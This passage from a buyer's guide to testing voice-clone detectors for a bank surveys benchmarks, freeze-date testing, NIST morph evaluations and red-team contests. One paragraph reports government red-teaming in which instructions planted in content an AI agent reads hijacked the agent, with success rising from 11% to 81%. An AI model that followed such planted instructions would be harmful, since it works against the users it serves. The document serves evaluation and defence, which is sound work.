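Earlier databases used about 100 speakers recorded in studio conditions, but the fifth edition used almost 2,000, who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment. It also had 32 attack algorithms, with eight in the training set, eight others in the development set (which entrants used to check their systems), and 16 more in the final test. The organisers trimmed the silences from the start and end of the final test's recordings, which removed the shortcut that had existed in the 2019 data.

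#### Tuning attacks against stand-in detectors

In earlier editions the organisers had checked only that the fakes could fool a speaker-verification system. For ASVspoof 5 they also wanted fakes that could fool a detector, and Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, explain how they got them:

1. One group of volunteers built speech synthesisers, and the organisers used the output to train stand-in detectors.
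2. A second group built cloning systems, ran their clones past the stand-ins, and adjusted the systems to get more clones through.
3. The second group then used the adjusted systems to clone a fresh set of speakers, and these clones went into the development set and the final test.

Seven of the final 16 attacks also had an adversarial filter, a small distortion designed to make software misjudge the audio. The Malafide filter targets detectors, and the Malacopula filter targets speaker verification. One attack used both.

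A bank could copy this procedure with any detector it can run freely. It lets the attackers adapt somewhat, which staff using default settings can't do. But the volunteers adapted to the stand-in detectors and never saw the entrants' systems, so their attacks are still easier to detect than those of a fraudster who can probe the bank's actual product.

We can't tell how much the tuning raised the detectors' error rates. The organisers' two baseline detectors, which had done well on earlier databases, had equal error rates of 29.1% and 36.0%. They have the same designs as two of the stand-ins, so the tuning may have affected them more than other detectors. But the speakers, equipment and algorithms were all new too, and there was no untuned version of each attack for comparison.

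About half of the 16 attacks in the final test have their own numbers but build on a system that also appears in the development set, sometimes adding only a filter or a new component. In the 2019 edition's terms, many were varied attacks rather than wholly unknown ones.

#### The best and typical scores

Entrants could compete under closed rules, which allowed only the challenge's own training data, or open rules, which also allowed outside data and large pretrained speech models. These are the equal error rates for the main detection task, with medians calculated from the published scores:

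| Rules | Best entry | Median entry |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 8.6% | 23.9% |
| Open | 2.6% | 6.7% |

The open results are a better guide to what a vendor can do, since vendors are free to use pretrained models. Even in those results, the typical entry made more than twice as many errors as the best.

The organisers did not rank entries by equal error rate, though. They used

cost = 1.9 × false alarm rate + miss rate

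at whichever threshold gave the lowest cost. The 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine speaker. If the bank accepts the tenfold cost but only one call in 1,000 is a clone, the weight on false alarms becomes about 100. The ranking could look quite different at that weight, so the bank would have to recalculate it.

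Choosing the best threshold afterwards also hides how much worse a detector can do at a threshold fixed in advance. The organisers calculated a second cost at such a threshold. The best open entry had a cost of 0.075 at its ideal threshold and 1.0 at the fixed one, where it accepted every fake. Fifteen of the 34 open entries had a cost of 1 or more at the fixed threshold. At least for the leaders, this happened because their scores ran from 0 to 1 while the threshold assumed a different scale, and a simple conversion fixed most of the problem. Still, a buyer who installs a product with the wrong threshold gets the higher cost.

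#### Which attacks were hardest

In January 2026, Wang, Delgado and colleagues published *ASVspoof 5*, a fuller analysis of the results of 53 teams. Under closed rules, the hardest attack they single out was MaryTTS, which had also defeated the entrants of 2015. The easiest were two modern systems that can clone a voice from a short sample. Adding the Malafide filter to another modern system made it substantially harder to detect. The Malacopula filter reduced detection less, as one would expect of a filter aimed at speaker verification, and the top closed entry did better on two attacks with Malacopula than on the same attacks without it.

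Under open rules, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks. Adversarial attacks were still somewhat harder than ordinary ones, but the gap was much smaller. The hardest attack was now A28, a ready-made copy of YourTTS that anyone can download. Its median cost among the better half of entries was 0.33, more than four times the best entry's cost over all attacks. A28 was this hard even though the development set had included another version of YourTTS.

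Later detectors show the same unevenness. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 3.6% over all of ASVspoof 5, but the rates for single attacks run from 0.5% to 7.7%, with A28 again the worst. The rates varied less across kinds of compression, from 2.9% to 4.5%. The difficult attacks for the system in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) include six of the adversarial ones and MaryTTS. The bank therefore can't assume that a list of difficult attacks for one product applies to another.

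#### Neural audio compression

Encodec, which compresses audio with a neural network, hurt detection more than any other kind of processing. Under closed rules, the best entry had a cost of 0.35 on recordings compressed with Encodec, and the runner-up had 0.55. Under open rules, the median cost for the better half of entries was 0.26 on these recordings, compared with less than 0.2 for conventional compression.

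*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports larger losses in tests of seven detectors with seven neural compressors. One detector's equal error rate rose from 0.7% on uncompressed audio to 1.5% after light conventional compression and 26% after heavy conventional compression. After neural compression, it ranged from 13% to 62%, depending on the compressor. A rate above 50% means the detector tended to rate genuine speech as more fake than the fakes.

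Neural compressors rebuild speech much as speech generators do, so they can leave similar traces in a genuine recording. Because the ASVspoof organisers compressed both genuine and fake speech, some of the loss probably came from genuine speakers who now sounded synthetic. That matters if customers start calling through apps that compress speech this way. The organisers didn't count Encodec as a telephone format and left it out of their telephone track, so for now the bank can treat it as a trick a fraudster might try. It should test neurally compressed clones against ordinary genuine calls, a different comparison from the challenge's.

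### The same detectors on other recordings

All of these tests used fakes made by researchers. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Müller, Czempin and colleagues retested published voice detectors on recordings from the internet and found that they did far worse than on ASVspoof data. Their recordings, of 58 celebrities and politicians, became a standard test called In-the-Wild. Deepfake-Eval-2024 later found the same for three audio detectors whose scores had been almost perfect.

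Detectors have improved on In-the-Wild since then, but unevenly. After ASVspoof 5, four of the five best open teams agreed to run their systems on In-the-Wild and on older ASVspoof data. Wang and colleagues also trained a simpler detector using only the ASVspoof 5 training set. The table gives equal error rates.

| Test recordings | Four leading entries | Simpler detector |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% | 10.6% |
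| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% | 8.1% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | 10.6–14.9% | 5.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9–14.7% | 2.5% |

The leading entries did worse on fakes from 2019 than on the much newer ones in ASVspoof 5. Some of this gap may come from unfamiliar genuine speech, as in 2021, rather than from the attacks.

The simpler detector's results are more worrying for a buyer. It had a higher error rate on ASVspoof 5 than 28 of the 34 open entries, but a lower one than all four leading entries on every other collection in the table. The two columns don't use exactly the same clips, since the teams scored samples of 6,000, but the differences are large. One possible explanation is that entrants could submit up to four times a day during the contest and see their scores on part of the final test. They never saw the attacks' labels, but they could keep whatever changes raised their scores.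 A vendor that has tuned its product to a well-known benchmark may have gained its lead in the same way.

Wang and colleagues also varied the simpler detector's training data to see whether training on some attacks helped it detect others. Adding the 2015 training set to ASVspoof 5's reduced the error over 14 pooled test collections from 15.2% to 12.7%, so decade-old attacks were still useful. But the error on Codecfake, a collection of speech from neural compressors, rose from 21.7% to 25.9%. On another collection, FakeOrReal, training on the 2015 attacks alone gave an error of 5.9%, half that from training on ASVspoof 5 alone. No combination worked well on every collection, so a vendor's claim to have trained on more attacks, or on newer ones, is weak evidence of how the product will do on a particular new tool.

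ASVspoof 5 itself is now close to solved. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), published in November by the vendor that came first in VendorBench-100, reports an equal error rate less than one-eighteenth of the best challenge entry's, which puts it under 0.15%. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from each of 15 of the 16 attacks, including those with adversarial filters. It was weaker against one speech synthesiser and on audio that had been compressed twice.

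This progress is impressive and shows that none of those 15 attacks is inherently undetectable. But the ASVspoof 5 database has been public since December 2024, according to its repository record, *ASVspoof 5* (Singh, 2024). Even a developer who never trains on the test clips can learn from two years of papers which attacks are hard to detect, so the result is weaker evidence about new tools than the same score would have been during the contest.

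### Reporting each attack and the worst one

Suppose a detector misses 1% of the clones from one generator and 40% of those from another. If the second generator supplies 10% of the clips in the test, the average miss rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

If it supplies half of them, the average is 20.5%. The detector is the same in both cases, and only the number of clips someone chose to make with each tool differs.

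The mix of attacks can also decide which product wins. In 2015 the organisers gave each of the ten attacks equal weight, a choice not based on real fraud. S10 therefore counted for a tenth of the average, and entry A beat entry B. If S10 had counted for less than about 3.4%, B would have won.

The bank should therefore ask for the miss rate on each attack, along with the number of clips and a confidence interval:

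| Generator | Clips | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Second | 100 | 40 | 40% | 31% to 50% |

All the rates must come from one threshold, because the bank won't know which tool a caller is using. The 2015 averages instead used a separate ideal threshold for each attack. When Wu and colleagues pooled the scores, with a single threshold for all ten attacks, the error rates rose by 65% on average.

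The worst result in a table also needs care, because it can be bad luck when there are few clips. If a detector's true miss rate is 5% for clones from each of six tools, and the bank makes 20 clips with each tool, there is a 38% chance that the detector will miss 15% or more of the clips from at least one of them.

Testing in two rounds is a sensible way to deal with this. The bank could start with ten clips from each of many tools and flag any tool with two or more misses. A tool whose clips get past the detector 40% of the time has a 95% chance of being flagged, while one whose clips get past 1% of the time has less than a 1% chance. The team can then make a hundred fresh clips with each flagged tool and report the miss rate from those clips alone.

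The worst case shouldn't be the only figure either. The tool that most often gets past the detector may be too slow or unconvincing for fraudsters to use, so a bank that judged products only by that tool could prepare for the wrong attack. With a miss rate for each tool, the team can also calculate an average weighted by how often each tool appears in its fraud files. If the mix changes, it can update the average without running the detector again.

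## Testing with attacks the vendor could not have trained on

A table of miss rates for each cloning tool does not show whether the vendor trained the detector on those tools. A 1% miss rate is good evidence of how the detector will perform on future tools only if the vendor had not trained it on the tool tested.

Researchers can ensure that a detector has not seen the test attacks by controlling its training. With six generators, for example, they train the detector on fakes from five, test it on the sixth, and repeat until each generator has been left out once. They have to leave out the whole generator, because if they set aside only some clips from each, the detector would still learn every generator's quirks from the rest. TalkingHeadBench used a protocol of this kind, and the ASVspoof organisers separate their attacks on the same principle.

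The bank can't do this, because the vendors trained their products before the bank approached them. It could ask a vendor to retrain without one particular tool, but that would be expensive, and the result would not be the detector that the vendor is selling. The bank could also ask which tools the vendor trained on. Many vendors will refuse, and they can reasonably say that such a list would help a fraudster choose a tool. Others won't know, because a vendor that collects training clips from the web will pick up synthetic speech that isn't labelled with the tool that made it.

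The bank can still find out whether the vendor finished the detector before a tool came out. If the vendor finished it in August, they can't have trained it on a tool that came out in October, unless they had early access to that tool.

### The freeze-date test

The freeze date is the last day on which the vendor changed the product. The fraud team can build a test around it:

1. Record each product's version number and freeze date, and get both from the vendor in writing.
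2. Find cloning tools released after the latest freeze date, and note the evidence for each release date.
3. Make clones with the old tools and the new ones from the same scripts and speakers, and send them all down the same telephone line.
4. Run both groups through the detector at one threshold, chosen beforehand.
5. Report the miss rate for each group, the gap between them, and the result for every tool.

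The first step is easy if the bank installs the software itself, because it can compute a checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A product on the vendor's own servers is harder to check, since the vendor could update it overnight. The team could send the same fifty clips on the first and last days of the test and compare the scores. The vendor has probably changed something if the scores differ and probably hasn't if they match, though a small update might not affect those fifty clips.

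A recent release date doesn't prove that a cloning tool was new to the vendor. The tool's maker may have given a detection company early access to it, and a tool with a new brand name may contain an old model or old components, like those in most of the attacks withheld in the 2015 ASVspoof challenge. The bank should therefore note, as far as it can tell, which of its recently released tools are new and which are updates of something older.

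Suppose the third vendor froze its detector on 1 September 2026. The team makes fifty clips with each of the six tools already in its collection and fifty with each of six tools released after that date.

| Tools | Clips | Missed | Miss rate | Lowest and highest rate for one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six old tools | 300 | 9 | 3% | 0% and 8% |
| Six new tools | 300 | 54 | 18% | 0% and 76% |

The 15-percentage-point gap is not spread evenly across the new tools. If the misses on the six new tools were 0, 1, 1, 2, 12 and 38, then four of the tools were no harder to detect than the old ones, and one tool accounts for most of the gap. Another six tools might have included two like that one, or none. Even if the team had drawn the six at random from all new tools, finding one that defeated the detector would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from under 1% to 64% of all new tools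 defeating it. The gap is a reason for caution about this product, but it can't be used to forecast the product's miss rate.

The new tools may also be better, so that a detector would miss more of their clones even after training on them. The team can get some idea of this by running a free detector whose published training data include none of the twelve tools. If that detector also misses more of the new clones than the old ones, the new clones are probably harder to detect regardless of training. The bank loses the same money either way, but an update from the vendor should fix a gap caused by unfamiliar tools and may do little about one caused by better clones.

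A detector can have a small gap and still perform poorly. One that misses 30% of both groups has no gap, so the team should report both miss rates as well as the difference.

If the freeze date is recent, there may be only a handful of new tools to test with. The bank could then ask the vendor for the version it was selling a year ago and test that on everything released since. This would show roughly how today's version might do in a year without updates. The estimate assumes that next year's tools will differ from this year's about as much as this year's did from last year's, which may be optimistic.

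### How NIST keeps its test images secret

NIST has run a similar test for years, on faces rather than voices. It concerns morphs, photographs that blend two people's faces into one. Anyone can make a morph with a phone app. If a passport office accepts one, both people can travel on the same passport, because the photograph looks enough like each of them to pass a border guard or a face-recognition gate.

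Developers of morph detectors send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on images that the developers have never seen. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, describe this use of sequestered data as standard practice in many of NIST's biometric evaluations. Some of the morphs come from publicly available methods, and others from methods that NIST keeps secret along with the images.

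NIST also keeps the kind of version record the bank needs. The evaluation's public page, NIST's *FATE MORPH*, lists submissions by number and date. For example, results for secunet-003, from the company secunet, appeared in February 2025, and those for secunet-004 in January 2026. The University of Bologna's BioLab runs a similar test and accepts software built to NIST's specification, so a developer can easily enter both.

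If a product runs only on the vendor's servers, the bank has to send the vendor its test clips, but it can limit how many it sends. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* reports that the organisers scored the top entries again on a private test set, to catch any that had overfitted to the first one. The bank could likewise hold back half of its new clips and use them only on the final two products.

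Keeping test images secret is not enough if the vendor knows the technique used to make them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, July 2020) reported that detectors working from a single photograph generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. The one exception was the University of Bologna's detector, which missed only 5% of the morphs in one set. NIST had kept the source photographs for that set secret, but it had made the morphs with a technique from the same university, which the developers knew.

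Even that advantage disappeared when NIST printed the same morphs and scanned them back in, as happens to photographs that arrive by post. The Bologna detector's miss rate rose by 49%, which presumably means percentage points, since a 49% relative increase from a rate of 5% would hardly be worth reporting. Most of the other detectors made the opposite error and flagged most of the scanned photographs, including genuine ones.

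### One photograph or two

NIST tests two kinds of morph detector. A single-photo detector examines only the suspect photo, which may be all a passport office has. A differential detector compares the suspect photo with a second one known to be genuine, such as one a border gate has just taken of the traveller.

Both single-photo and differential detectors had improved a great deal by 2025. In August, NIST reported that the best single-photo detectors could catch up to 100% of morphs, at a false alarm rate of 1%, if they had trained on examples from the same morphing software. The share could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught between 72% and 90%, whether the morphing software was open-source or closed.

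Which kind is better depends on how many attacks come from unfamiliar tools. Suppose a single-photo detector catches every morph from familiar tools and 40% of the rest. If u is the share of morphs from unfamiliar tools, it catches

(1 − u) × 100% + u × 40%

of them overall. This falls below 90% when u passes 17%, and below 72% when u passes 47%. A passport office that saw only old morphing apps would do better with the single-photo detector. But a forger can raise u to 100% by downloading something new, and the differential detector then catches about twice as many morphs or more.

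A buyer who tested single-photo and differential detectors only on familiar morphs would have ranked them in the wrong order for that situation. The single-photo detector would have looked nearly perfect, while the differential one would have missed at least a tenth of the morphs.

Single-photo detectors still had trouble with new kinds of morph in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, which reports on a May talk by Mei Ngan, who works on the NIST evaluation. NIST had recently added morphs from two diffusion-based methods. One of the leading differential detectors caught about 72% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate. That is the bottom of the 2025 range, so a buyer should probably not count on 90%.

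The survey *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) describes an experiment by Colbois and colleagues on three families of morphing technique, in which detectors tuned to one family did poorly on the others. *R-FLoRA* (2026), which proposes a new single-photo detector, also identifies poor detection of unseen morphing techniques as a persistent weakness of the field.

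Developers are making some progress on this. One approach is to add the kinds of flaw found in morphs to ordinary photographs and train a detector on those, without using any morphing tool. Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana told the same May workshop that this had improved her team's results on high-quality morphs and across different kinds of attack, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. A single-photo product trained this way might have a much smaller gap than the NIST figures suggest, and a freeze-date test would be a good way to check.

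The summary table on NIST's public evaluation page uses a false alarm rate of 0.3%, which is stricter than the 1% in the figures above, so the same detector will usually have a higher miss rate in that table.

### What the morph results mean for choosing a product

A single-photo detector looks for flaws that the software left behind, such as odd skin texture or smudges around the irises and nostrils. These flaws vary from tool to tool, and a forger can touch them up. A differential detector usually builds on face recognition and checks whether two pictures show the same person. Whatever tool made it, a morph has to contain a good deal of a second person's face, or that person couldn't use it. The forger therefore can't remove this evidence without spoiling the fraud.

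So the choice between two kinds of product can matter more than the choice between vendors. A passport agency could carefully test a dozen single-photo products, choose the best, and still have a detector that fails on the next morphing app. A product's general quality is also a poor guide to how well it handles morphs. In her May talk, Ngan showed that over seven years leading face-recognition products had come to make far fewer errors on ordinary photographs, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

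The better kind of morph detection needs a trusted second photograph, which a passport office does not have when it receives a first application by post. For a renewal it can use the applicant's earlier pictures, as Ngan and Grother suggest, but ageing, injury and poor image quality can all make an honest applicant look like a different person. They also point out that one of the most effective defences is to prevent morphs from being submitted, for instance by having staff take the photograph.

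All three products on the bank's shortlist are of the first kind, since they look for traces of synthesis in the call audio. Copying the differential approach by comparing the caller with a stored recording of the customer probably wouldn't work. A morph can't match either of its two faces perfectly because it is a compromise between them, but a clone imitates only one voice, and better cloning tools produce closer matches.

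The bank could instead consider checks that don't depend on how the caller sounds, such as calling back on the customer's registered number or asking for confirmation in the bank's app. Fraudsters have ways round these too, for example by taking over the customer's phone number, so the bank would have to test them against different attacks. But a new cloning tool would not make them weaker. If the bank tests only voice detectors, it won't find out whether its money would have been better spent on something else.

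### NIST's programme for forensic examiners

NIST is developing similar advice for forensic examiners, whose conclusions about a picture or recording may be used in court. Its programme page, *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (May 2026, updated in August), describes planned guidelines that would train examiners to validate detection software themselves. America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document, had recommended that NIST consider turning the programme into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark.

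The core of the method is to train detectors on older fakes and test them on both older and newer ones. NIST wants the test material to resemble real casework, including "dirty" evidence such as low-bitrate surveillance footage and files compressed by social media sites. The planned guidelines also call for periodic reassessment.

To teach all this, NIST is preparing a Challenge Kit with a sample dataset of genuine and manipulated media, a scoring package, and a technical document that covers the process from defining the task to writing a report fit for a court. Examiners practise on the sample and then build test sets for their own agencies. This seems the right way to use a shared dataset, because vendors will easily get the sample once NIST has given it to examiners across the country, but they won't have the sets that each agency builds for itself.

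An examiner who uses a finished commercial product, like the bank, can't control its training. The examiner can still compare older and newer fakes by sorting them into those from before and after the product's freeze date. The scoring package focuses on the AUC and the ROC curve, which plots the share of fakes caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The curve is more useful to a buyer, because a product with a high AUC can still miss a large share of fakes at the chosen threshold.

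An early experiment from the programme shows the value of testing on newer fakes. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (Guan, Zhang and Horan, 2024) describes two anonymous image detectors, System 1 and System 2, that had both trained on fakes from older generators. The researchers tested each on one dataset from known generators and two from newer, unknown ones. System 1 struggled with the unknown generators, while System 2 handled them well. Two anonymous systems can't show how common either outcome is, but a buyer who had tested them only on older fakes would have missed this difference.

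Buyers may come across NIST's statement, on the *GenAI* page for its 2026 deepfake evaluation, that current detection systems lose 45–50% of their performance between academic tests and operational use. The numbers match the drops in AUC for open-source detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024. If NIST took them from there, they don't describe commercial products, and nobody measured them in an operational setting.

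### The Homeland Security identity tests

The Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally is closer to an actual purchase, since it is partly meant to help agencies and companies choose a product. According to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*, the 2025 rally had three phases. The first tested software that matches a selfie to the photograph on an identity document, and the second tested software that checks whether the document is genuine. The third concerned presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask.

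For the document phase, the department's own investigators helped supply the forgeries through their forensic laboratory, a source that a bank's fraud team doesn't have. Biometric Update reported that one product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, so it would be useless to any customer.

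The selfie matchers did better, with five of 16 meeting the department's goals. The two phases had different targets and different attacks, so their results are only loosely comparable. The difference may still reflect the same pattern as with morphs, since a selfie matcher compares two pictures and a document checker usually has only one.

These results give one rate of accepted fakes for each product, combining familiar and new kinds of forgery, so a buyer can't tell whether a product fails mainly on the new ones.

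*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department extended the rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September 2026. The department is taking applications in stages for document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes document tests that use genuine and counterfeit documents, smartphone images and independent measurement of error rates. If the department also published each product's version and the release dates of the generators it used, buyers could compare each product's performance on old and new fakes. Sharing deepfake data should help vendors improve their products, but buyers should treat any shared sample as familiar to vendors from then on.

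There is also a limit to what any laboratory can reproduce. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *NIST Symposium*, distinguish three kinds of biometric test:

| Kind of test | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technology test | Software processes stored images or recordings | Leaves out how people use the equipment and what staff do with the result |
| Scenario test | Volunteers use the system in a mock-up of the real setting | Testers can't repeat it exactly, and cost limits it to hundreds of people |
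| Operational test | Real customers use the real system | Testers don't know who is an impostor and may never find out |

NIST's morph evaluation and the bank's test on recorded calls are both technology tests. For morphs, Ngan has suggested something closer to the third kind, in which an agency runs a detector behind the scenes and investigates the photographs it flags. The bank could do the same with live calls before signing a contract. This would measure false alarms on real traffic well, but the bank would learn about clones the detector missed only if customers complained.

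### New tools that nobody chose to beat the detector

A cloning tool released last month is new to the vendor, but its makers were trying to produce natural-sounding speech, not to get past the vendor's detector. They may well have built it from components that the detector was already trained to recognize. The fraud team chose the tool because it came out after the freeze date rather than for its ability to evade detection.

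In the example, the third vendor's detector missed 18% of the clones from six new tools. A fraudster who tried all six and kept the most successful would get 76% of clones through, and could then change that tool's settings, add background noise and call again. The freeze-date test does not include this trial and error, because the staff made every clip without seeing how the detector responded.

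In NIST's 2026 deepfake evaluation, the organisers go further by altering synthetic images with adversarial attacks while keeping them realistic to human viewers. But they use the same alterations for every detector, whereas a fraudster with access to the bank's telephone line has to beat only the bank's detector. The 18% is therefore an estimate of what would happen if fraudsters moved to new tools without taking the detector into account.

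## Getting attacks from people who are trying to defeat the product

To include trial and error in its test, the bank needs a red team whose members can send a clone to the detector, see whether it gets through, and adjust the next one.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, measured how much difference this can make, though for another kind of product. It tested how well an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks such as answering email, resisted hijacking. A hijacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack in AgentDojo, a public test set, succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model,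 and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

The testers developed these attacks on some of the tasks in a simulated office and scored them on others, so the 81% doesn't come from tuning the attacks to the scored tasks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model resisted the old attacks in the public set much better than its predecessor had, so a buyer who relied on that set would have been badly misled. The test covered only one model, which is now long out of date, so buyers can't use the size of the jump to predict results for other products.

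About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. That result alone is weak evidence, because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. Even if each attempt had only a 1 in 6,400 chance of success, independent of the others, a model would have had a 95% chance of being hijacked at least once.

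Two other findings are more useful to a buyer. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and was not consistently related to their capability. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. If voice detectors behave similarly, the bank could save money by having its red team attack the strongest of the three products first and then trying the successful clones on the other two.

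### Who could attack the bank's detector

The bank can get attackers from five places. The costs below are rough, and the contractor's fee assumes three people working for ten days at £1,200 a day each.

| Source | Cost to the bank | Skill | Incentive | Independence | Attacks it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's staff | A few days' salaries | Good on the bank's procedures, usually poor on speech technology | To finish and return to their jobs | Free of the vendor, but may favour a product they recommended | Anything that needs special tools or weeks of work |
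| A team the vendor pays | Nothing directly | Often high, with full access to the detector | To keep the vendor as a client | Low | Attacks outside the scope the vendor chose |
| An independent contractor | £36,000 | Varies, but the bank can check past work | A fee, whether or not they succeed | High, if the bank pays and receives the full report | Attacks that take longer than the contract or need another speciality |
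| A public bounty | Prizes, and staff time to check claims | Anything from none to the best available | A prize for each success | High | Attacks that cost more to develop than the prize, or are worth more to a criminal |
| A two-sided contest | High to run, almost nothing to read about | Mostly researchers | Rank, prizes and publications | High | Attacks on products that nobody entered, or on the bank's own procedures |

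The vendor's team may well be the most skilled of these, since it can study the detector's internals. But the vendor decides what the team may attack and what the customer gets to read. The bank should ask for the full report, with the dates of any fixes. A report that lists several successful attacks is probably better evidence of a serious effort than one that lists none.

With a contractor, the bank can set the rules itself. A contractor who earns the same fee whether or not the attacks succeed has little reason to keep working hard late in the contract, so it makes sense to hold back part of the fee as a bonus for each successful method. The bank should also check that the team knows about speech. Many security testers have worked mainly on networks and software, and would look for a way to bypass the detector before trying to fool it. Finding a bypass can be useful, but it would not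 help the bank choose between three detectors.

A bounty costs little if nobody wins it, but the bank then can't conclude much, because it doesn't know whether a thousand people tried or none did. Someone without scruples also won't hand over a reusable method for £2,000 if one successful fraudulent call brings in £5,000. The bank would need dummy accounts and volunteers' voices for people to attack, and fraudsters would learn from the announcement which detector the bank was considering.

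For this purchase, the bank could sensibly have staff spend two days attacking all three products, drop any they beat easily, and pay a contractor to attack the rest. A single bank could hardly run a two-sided contest, but researchers have run several, whose results show what to expect from people who are trying to win.

### Contests between makers of fakes and detectors

In a two-sided contest, some teams make fakes and others try to detect them. Attackers are harder to recruit than defenders.

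| Contest | Material | Teams making fakes | Teams detecting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFake Game Competition 2021, final round | Face-swap images | 21 | 28 |
| DeepFake Game Competition 2022 | Face-swap videos | 10, plus the organisers | 25 |
| Audio Deepfake Detection challenge 2022 | Speech | 14 | 33 |
| Audio Deepfake Detection challenge 2023 | Speech | 14 | 49 |
| NIST GenAI pilot 2024 | Written summaries | 6 | 11 |

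The organisers of the 2021 DeepFake Game Competition suspected that fewer people made fakes because making them takes more time. A buyer planning a red team should expect the same and budget for it.

#### Face swaps

The 2021 contest lasted six weeks, alternating weekly between making fakes and detecting them. It tested each detector on every set of fakes on the previous week's leaderboard, and each set of fakes against the previous round's detectors. *DFGC 2021* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best detector's AUC was 0.98 in the first round, 0.85 in the second and 0.94 in the third. But the median fell in every round, from above 0.8 to about 0.6.

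Even the 0.94 overstates how well the detectors would perform at a bank, because their makers got to respond last. In the final week they sent in 1,050 submissions and could see their scores against the fakes they had to catch. A bank, by contrast, installs the detector first, and fraudsters then respond to it.

The contest gives some idea of how much moving last helps. The organisers gave each set of fakes a combined score for image quality, likeness and evasion. In the third round, the best set scored 2.83 against the second round's detectors. When the organisers rescored the same images against the final detectors, no set scored above 2.42. Only the evasion part of the score could have changed, so the contest's formula implies that the detectors' average AUC on the set that had scored 2.83 rose by at least 0.2.

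The 2022 contest used video and had five people rate how convincing the fakes were, because a fake can get past a detector without convincing a person. In the second round, one team's fakes had the second-highest evasion score, but the raters gave them only 1.8 out of 5 for realism. The bank needs a similar condition: a clone should count as a success only if a listener who knows the customer's voice would accept it. Otherwise, the red team may win with audio that no call handler would mistake for a person.

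The attackers also varied widely in skill. *DFGC 2022* (Peng, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that evasion scores in the final round ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 out of 10 against the same three detectors. A buyer who had hired the weakest team would have thought those detectors were almost impossible to evade.

The winning detector's AUC fell from 0.95 on the public test to 0.91 on the private one, which combined contestants' fakes with clips from face-swap apps and YouTube. Another detector beat the winner on the contestants' fakes in the private test, with an AUC of 0.93, but scored 0.45 on the clips from apps and YouTube. It flagged 83% of the genuine clips in that part, most of which came from films and television. A red team sends only attacks and would never have exposed this fault, so the bank still needs its thousand genuine calls.

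#### Speech

The Audio Deepfake Detection (ADD) challenges included a "fake game" with cloned Mandarin speech. In 2022 the organisers tested detectors on 112,861 clips, then added 4,000 made by the attacking teams and tested the detectors again. The lowest equal error rate rose from 8.3% to 11.0%. *ADD 2022* (Yi, Fu and colleagues, 2022) also reports that the average rose from 20.7% to 43.1%, but this average counts each missing entry as an error rate of 100%, and far more teams skipped the second round. For the 19 teams that entered both rounds, the average rose from 13.5% to 16.1%.

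The effect is larger in the attackers' own results. On average, the attacking teams got 56.1% of their clips past the detectors, and the best team got 93.8% through. The overall error rate hardly reflects this because the attackers' clips made up only 3.4% of the second test. If the bank adds its red team's clones to a large test collection and reports one miss rate, it will likewise hide how often the clones got through.

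The attackers' success rates may even be lower than the bank would see. The organisers set each detector's threshold at its equal error rate, which for the best entry meant flagging 11% of genuine speech. A bank that can tolerate only 1% false alarms would have to set a higher threshold, which would let more clones through.

In 2023 both sides had two rounds. For the second, the organisers also named a free detector that attackers could run on their own computers. *ADD 2023* (Yi, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives separate results for that detector and for the rival teams' detectors, which the attackers couldn't inspect. One team got 77% of its clips past the free detector but only 28% past its rivals' detectors. Another got 23% past the free detector and 52% past its rivals' detectors. A red team that practises on a stand-in may therefore give the bank quite the wrong impression of the product.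 The volunteers who tuned clones for ASVspoof 5 also had only stand-ins.

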